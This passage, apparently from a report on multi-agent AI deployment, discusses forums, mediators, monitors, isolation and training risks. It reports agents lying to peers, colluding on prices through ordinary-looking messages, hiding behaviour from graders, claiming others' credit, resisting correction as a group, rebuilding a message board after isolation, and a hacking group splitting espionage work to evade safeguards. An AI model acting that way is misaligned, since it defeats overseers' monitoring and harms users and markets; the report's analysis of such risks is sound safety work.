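An operator can easily give agents a list of the other agents on their machine, with each one's user and task. The agents in the server experiment had to discover each other. Telling them at the start might have prevented some fights, though Anthropic didn't test this. Such a list would also help a hostile agent find targets, and it wouldn't resolve conflicts between the agents' instructions.

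A shared forum lets agents ask what happened before they retaliate, but agents can also use it to lie. In an Anthropic experiment, an agent had to make decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout sometimes lied, and nobody warned the agent that this might happen. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. The people who run a network may therefore need to warn weaker agents that messages can be false.

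Honest agents may also fail to share what matters. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision to make, such as whom to hire. The facts that every member knew pointed to the wrong choice, so the members had to share facts that only one of them knew to see the right one. A single agent given all the facts was nearly always right. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models did so 17% to 36% of the time. Giving agents a forum therefore does not guarantee that an agent will mention the instruction that explains a conflict.

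Forums can break down in other ways as they grow. Lee and colleagues warn that taking turns may work for a few agents but fail when many flood the channel to get in first. Chan and colleagues add that a message could hijack the agents that read it and make them pass it on.

When agents can't settle a dispute themselves, they can refer it to a person, but people are slow. If 100 agents each raise one dispute an hour and each dispute takes a person five minutes, the operator needs nine people to keep up. If software settles 95 of those 100 disputes, one person is enough. Tomašev and colleagues propose a system in which automated monitors enforce simple rules and flag problems, a second layer of software freezes accounts while it gathers evidence, and human experts decide the hardest cases.

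Such a system could still make mistakes faster than people can correct them. People may stop reading the warnings if the software flags too much, or never see a serious case if it flags too little. The monitors could also miss the same problems the agents miss. Anderson recommends running them on different models from the agents they watch, ideally from different model families.

A mediator can prevent some disputes by choosing for the agents. Suppose two agents in the request-limit game can each let a mediator choose. If both do, the mediator keeps each to its half, so both finish 3 jobs. If only one does, the mediator floods on that agent's behalf. Using the mediator is therefore never worse than flooding, and it is better if the other agent uses it too. Tewolde and colleagues tested this kind of mediator. Both agents have to know its rules in advance and trust it to follow them.

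### What training might change

Operators can also choose which models to allow on their network. In the game-building experiment, Anthropic gave some groups prescribed roles and others a chief executive, but neither made much difference. The choice of model mattered more, and only Sonnet 5 both worked on shared files and got most of its changes accepted. Anthropic doesn't say what in its training made this possible.

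In August 2025, Epoch AI predicted that developers would increasingly train agents to coordinate, because fixed roles written into prompts work only for tasks planned in advance. A year later, according to Anderson, the only such training publicly known was training agents to carry out work for an agent in charge. He expects developers to go further and warns that each kind of training could cause its own problems.

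Training agents to work together should reduce duplicated work and misunderstandings, but it can also make them easier to recruit into a harmful group. If the training rewards them for using few words, they may develop a shorthand that people can't follow.

Rewarding each agent for its own contribution could discourage free-riding, but only if the developer can measure contributions accurately. Otherwise, agents may learn to claim credit for others' work. They might also hide their own work so that nobody can build on it.

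Training agents to compete may teach them to exploit weaker rivals or seek power over them. Training agents to resist exploitation is also risky, because an agent that keeps its goal when a rival tries to change it may do the same when its user tries.

Developers could penalise bad behaviour during training by having another model grade it. Anderson warns that if the behaviour still earns a high reward, agents may learn to hide it, or to collude in ways the grader can't detect. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* recommends training that encourages cooperation while reducing collusion, coercion and deception. Those aims can conflict, because an agent needs many of the same skills to keep a fair agreement as to maintain a cartel.

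### Few tests involve several agents

An operator who wants to know how a model treats other agents will find little evidence on popular leaderboards or in developers' reports. Among the hundreds of benchmarks that several popular leaderboards tracked in April 2026, Tewolde and colleagues found only two on multi-agent systems, Vending-Bench and a set of tests of financial knowledge. Anderson found that the only multi-agent evaluations in developers' reports on their own models were Vending-Bench Arena and some basic tests of multi-agent ability for Claude Opus 5. Researchers have published many more experiments with groups of agents, but buyers are less likely to see them, and the experiments often use older models.

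Testing agents one at a time can miss harm that they cause together. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude for an espionage campaign by splitting the work into tasks that each looked harmless. Anderson uses this example to show that a group can be unsafe even if each member passes a safety test. He also cites Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, who show that agents can resist correction as a group even if each accepts it individually.

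Testing every possible group of models would take many tests. If a group can include more than one copy of the same model, five models can form 35 groups of three, and ten models can form 220. Varying the task or the permissions adds more cases. Testers would have to choose the combinations most likely to meet in practice.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's memo calls for tests for conflict, collusion and hostile influence among interacting agents. AI Frontiers describes a proposal for "model deployment cards", which would report how agents behave after release. The cards could reveal problems that tests miss, if companies are willing to publish them.

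### Keep agents apart or let them talk?

Isolating agents makes the most sense when they don't need to share anything. An agent that can't contact others can't recruit them, pass on stolen credentials or agree on prices with them. Isolation also limits the damage from a bad message or a faulty program. Chan and colleagues propose separate channels for agents' traffic, which an online service could shut down in an emergency without cutting off its human users. Tomašev and colleagues would go further and partly insulate whole markets of AI agents from the human economy, so that a sudden crash would be less likely to spread.

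Isolation is hard to maintain. It failed before the Hugging Face attack and among Anthropic's mathematics agents. Anderson reports that OpenAI's agents set up a message board, which OpenAI cleared without noticing what it was, and that the agents later set up another. An operator who relies on isolation should also plan for it to fail.

Letting agents talk can prevent misunderstandings and may help them work better. In one Anthropic experiment, 45 Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 security flaws in 15 software projects, while agents that worked separately found 21. This comparison overstates the forum's benefit, because the agents that used it generated about four times as much text and could search more of the code. Anthropic found the two groups about equally efficient in the parts that both searched. But only 12 flaws were found by both groups, so an operator might find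 more by using both methods.

The same forum could help agents divide a market. An operator could limit this risk by recording every message and banning talk about prices, while still allowing messages about who is using a file, what has failed and when a person needs to step in. These measures would probably stop the most open forms of collusion. But the sellers in Anthropic's pricing game matched each other's prices using only a public list, and agents could hide agreements in ordinary-looking messages. Stricter limits on communication would make collusion harder, but they would also make it harder for agents to explain an accident or arrange a truce.

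An operator should be more willing to let agents negotiate when an agreement harms nobody else, such as when two agents take turns using a test system. The operator may not be able to tell harmful agreements from harmless ones by the messages alone, because two sellers fixing a price can be just as polite and reliable.

Training agents to give way would also prevent fights, but their users may lose out. If an agent backs down whenever another claims a resource, a rival can take every resource by claiming it. Even when both agents are honest, one may quickly concede a question that their users should have decided, as when the losers of the language tournament gave up their tasks.

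When its goals conflict with another agent's, an agent could stop interfering, save its work and ask its user what to do. This avoids both a fight and an unauthorised concession, but the work may stop all night if the user is asleep. Users could reduce the delay by saying in advance what their agent may give up. For example, they might let it wait an hour for processor time but require it to ask before abandoning a programming language.
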